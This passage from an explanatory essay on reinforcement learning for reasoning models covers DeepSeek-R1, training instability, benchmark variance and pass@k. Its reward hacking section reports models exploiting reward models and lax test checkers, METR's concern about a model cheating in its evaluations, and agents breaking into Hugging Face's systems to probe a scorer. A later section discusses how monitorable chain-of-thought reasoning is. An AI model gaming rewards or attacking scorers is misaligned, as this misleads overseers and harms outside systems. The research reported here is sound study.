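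The model trained purely by this method, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without having been shown examples of this. Its output was also hard to read, and its reasoning mixed English and Chinese. The final DeepSeek-R1 therefore went through further rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some with learned reward models. These rounds hardly changed the AIME score (79.8%) but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 24.7 to 87.6.

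### What replaces the deadly triad?

GRPO doesn't bootstrap. Its target is the checker's result, which doesn't change when the network's weights do, so the runaway growth in the two-state example can't occur. RLHF with PPO does use a critic, but trains it on fairly recent data. Most of the deadly triad is therefore absent from language-model training, although the training can still collapse.

One reason is that the data are often slightly out of date. Guo and colleagues generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model's weights had already changed 15 times when it trained on the last batch. PPO's clipping is supposed to limit the harm this does, but in the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 they set ε to 10 instead of the usual 0.2. That allows probability ratios from −9 to 11, and since a ratio can't be negative, there was no lower limit. They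 report that a low ε cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a high one could make training unstable.

A less obvious source of stale data is the software. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and train with another, built for precision. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same text different probabilities even when they use identical weights, which makes the data off-policy from the start. Suppose the training program gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generation program does. Over an answer of 6,000 tokens, the ratio between their probabilities for the whole answer grows to about 400. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel out, but they can still add up over a long answer.

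*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary training with a version in which the two programs agreed exactly, and identified the mismatch alone as a significant trigger of collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch grows during training, along with noise in the gradients, and disputes that it is a fixed numerical flaw. In its experiments, a sudden rise in answer length gave early warning of a collapse, and lowering the learning rate at that point kept training stable. These findings are compatible, because a small numerical difference could start a problem that large, noisy updates then make worse. Researchers were still looking for the mismatch's origin in October 2026, when *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appeared.

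The answers can also become too similar. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model before and after GRPO training. In 16 answers to the same problem, the original model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model wrote 3.2. If the answers themselves become equally uniform, more groups will be entirely right or entirely wrong. Such groups give the network nothing to learn from, so progress will slow. This would look like plasticity loss, but the network may still be fully able to learn.

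The software mismatch comes from using large networks. A policy stored as a table wouldn't need two programs to read it, and if two were used, both would read the same number. The loss of variety is less specific to networks, because any method that keeps making successful actions more probable will narrow the policy, even if the policy is a table.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Each answer could run to thousands of tokens, but its reward depended only on whether the final result was correct and the format was right. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SD-Search* that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when a model that looks things up while it reasons gets the final answer wrong, training discourages a good search query as much as a pointless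 one.

Ma and colleagues address this by giving the same model a question's past attempts, marked to show which succeeded, and checking which search queries it then favours. They train the model to match those preferences without the hindsight. On seven question-answering tests, this beat the best method that used only the final result by 1.4 percentage points and added about 15% to the training time. *SHAPE* (2026) links such sparse rewards to unstable training and to models that reason too long about easy questions or stop too early on hard ones.

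Reinforcement learning has the most trouble with hard questions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers will contain no correct one in 85% of cases. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that training stagnates when this happens. DQN had the same problem with Montezuma's Revenge. Pretraining makes the first success more likely but doesn't help with problems the model never solves.

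### How reliable are the scores?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. It was largest on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40. On AIME, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

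These seeds control how finished models sample their answers, unlike the training seeds that Henderson and colleagues varied. Hochlehnert and colleagues asked the same models the same questions repeatedly, and the answers differed because the models choose tokens at random. Much of the variation is therefore what we would expect from a short test. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score will have a standard deviation of about 8 points, regardless of how it was trained. Averaging ten runs reduces this to under 3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten.

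Hardware made a difference too. One small model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

When the team retested several models under the same conditions, many published gains from reinforcement learning shrank or disappeared. The gains were weakest for small models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On AIME 2024, their improvements fell within the range that the starting model reached by chance. Reinforcement learning did more for models that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain of 62 points is far too large to be chance variation.

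Results also depend on the training seed, though the clearest recent evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught language models to reason in Greek. Three runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they measured, and they estimated that detecting even the largest of those effects would take about 11 runs per method. The loop between policy and data can't explain the spread, because supervised fine-tuning has no such loop.

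The reinforcement learning stage that followed was tested more carefully, against a control model trained with random rewards. With real rewards, the share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while the control showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that the real rewards, and not just the extra training, caused the improvement.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

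Reinforcement learning clearly makes models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

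For example, suppose a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its average score with one try per problem rises from 5% to 54%. With 100 tries per problem, the base model would solve over 99% of the problems on average, while the trained model would solve only 60%.

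Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Trained models solved more problems with one try at each, but base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. The number of problems a model could solve also tended to fall as training went on. They concluded that the reasoning in the trained models' answers was already present in the base models. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did add new reasoning patterns.

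A model with hundreds of tries may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass every test.

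*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of this, but attributes the limit that Yue and colleagues found to the training set-up rather than to reinforcement learning in general. The model never solves the problems that would require new reasoning, so they produce no reward and it can't learn from them under ordinary RLVR. The paper argues that the model needs some outside structure, such as a suitable order of problems, before it can learn anything new from rewards.

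Zhang and colleagues asked which changes in a model's behaviour produce the gain. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had raised their model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then left the base model as it was and changed only how it wrote its answers:

| Method | Score with one try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their top choices differ | 18.4% |
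| Trained model | 19.3% |

In the third row, the trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. The first word had a surprisingly large effect, probably because the trained model always opened with it and then reasoned at length. The later choices mattered more. Replacing the trained model's choices at the same points with the base model's top choices gave only 14.7%.

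If training only sharpened the base model, making its likely answers more likely, a program should be able to do the same without training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a sampling method meant to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescale, which would turn a 60% to 40% split into about 84% to 16%. It helped on an easier set of problems but brought no consistent gain on AIME. This isn't conclusive, because the method handled long answers poorly, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

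These results don't fully support either side. Most of the gain comes from a small number of decisions, and the base model can do the rest. But the trained model made those decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have made them itself. The combination also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which supports the finding that training loses some solutions. Zhang and colleagues' main model had about 4 billion weights and Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion, so neither study settles the question for the much larger training runs at leading companies.

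Evidence on transfer to new tests is mixed as well. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning dropped sharply on the newer AIME 2025, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning generalised more consistently. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work that found the opposite.

### Reward hacking

Language models, like the Atari agents, can exploit mistakes in a learned reward. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 test of this by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers split their human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to get high scores from one reward model and used the other to check its progress. The two scores were similar at first, but later the score used for training rose above the other because the language model was learning what that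 particular reward model scored highly. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

Guo and colleagues saw the same problem and avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks. They had no alternative for general helpfulness, so they used learned rewards there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training longer with them led to reward hacking.

A checker can be exploited too if it tests the wrong thing. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied this with programming problems, where a solution must be correct and fast enough for large inputs. They trained several models from the same starting point on the same problems, varying only the size of the test inputs. With small inputs, a slow program that tries every possibility can pass.

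On hard problems near the limit of the models' ability, models trained with easier tests wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on the full tests. Models trained with stricter tests wrote more programs that gave wrong answers, and they solved about the same share of problems. Only the reward differed, so the experiment shows that the reward caused the change in how the models failed.

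Zheng and colleagues also reduced the bad habit after training. They moved the model's weights from the loosely trained values to the strictly trained ones, and then further in the same direction. If a weight is 0.3 in the loose model and 0.5 in the strict one, going another half of that distance gives 0.6. The resulting models ran out of time or memory less often than any they had trained. Moving the weights too far made the models produce unusable output.

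Evidence from the most capable models is less controlled. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, called its time horizon. The estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Cheating can therefore distort both a model's training and the measurement of its ability.

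A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

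We might expect agents that have earned rewards by satisfying scorers to take an interest in the scorer, but this is an inference. The pause was a precaution and doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the attack. Showing that would require comparing models that differ only in their rewards, as Zheng and colleagues did, which is much harder with the largest models.

### Can people read the reasoning?

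Language models are easier to monitor than the agents that play Atari games in one respect, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. People or other programs can check that text for signs of cheating or mistakes without having to interpret a heat map. But the text is part of the model's output, not a direct record of what happens inside the network, and training can make it less informative.

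Rewarding only the final answer does not specifically encourage a model to write reasoning that others can check. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether the reasoning clearly supports one answer without the question. A second model predicts the answer from the reasoning alone, then again with the question included. If the prediction changes, the reasoning fails the test. The paper also measured whether the reasoning had a causal effect on the first model's answer, and it concludes that rewarding correct answers is not enough to ensure either property.

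The language a model reasons in can also make its reasoning hard for users to read. Before fine-tuning, the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos studied never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek, so a user who knew only Greek couldn't have followed them. After supervised fine-tuning, they reasoned in Greek in about 98% of cases, and later reinforcement learning didn't undo this, although it rewarded only accuracy. Guo and colleagues had to add a reward for keeping to one language, which made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance.
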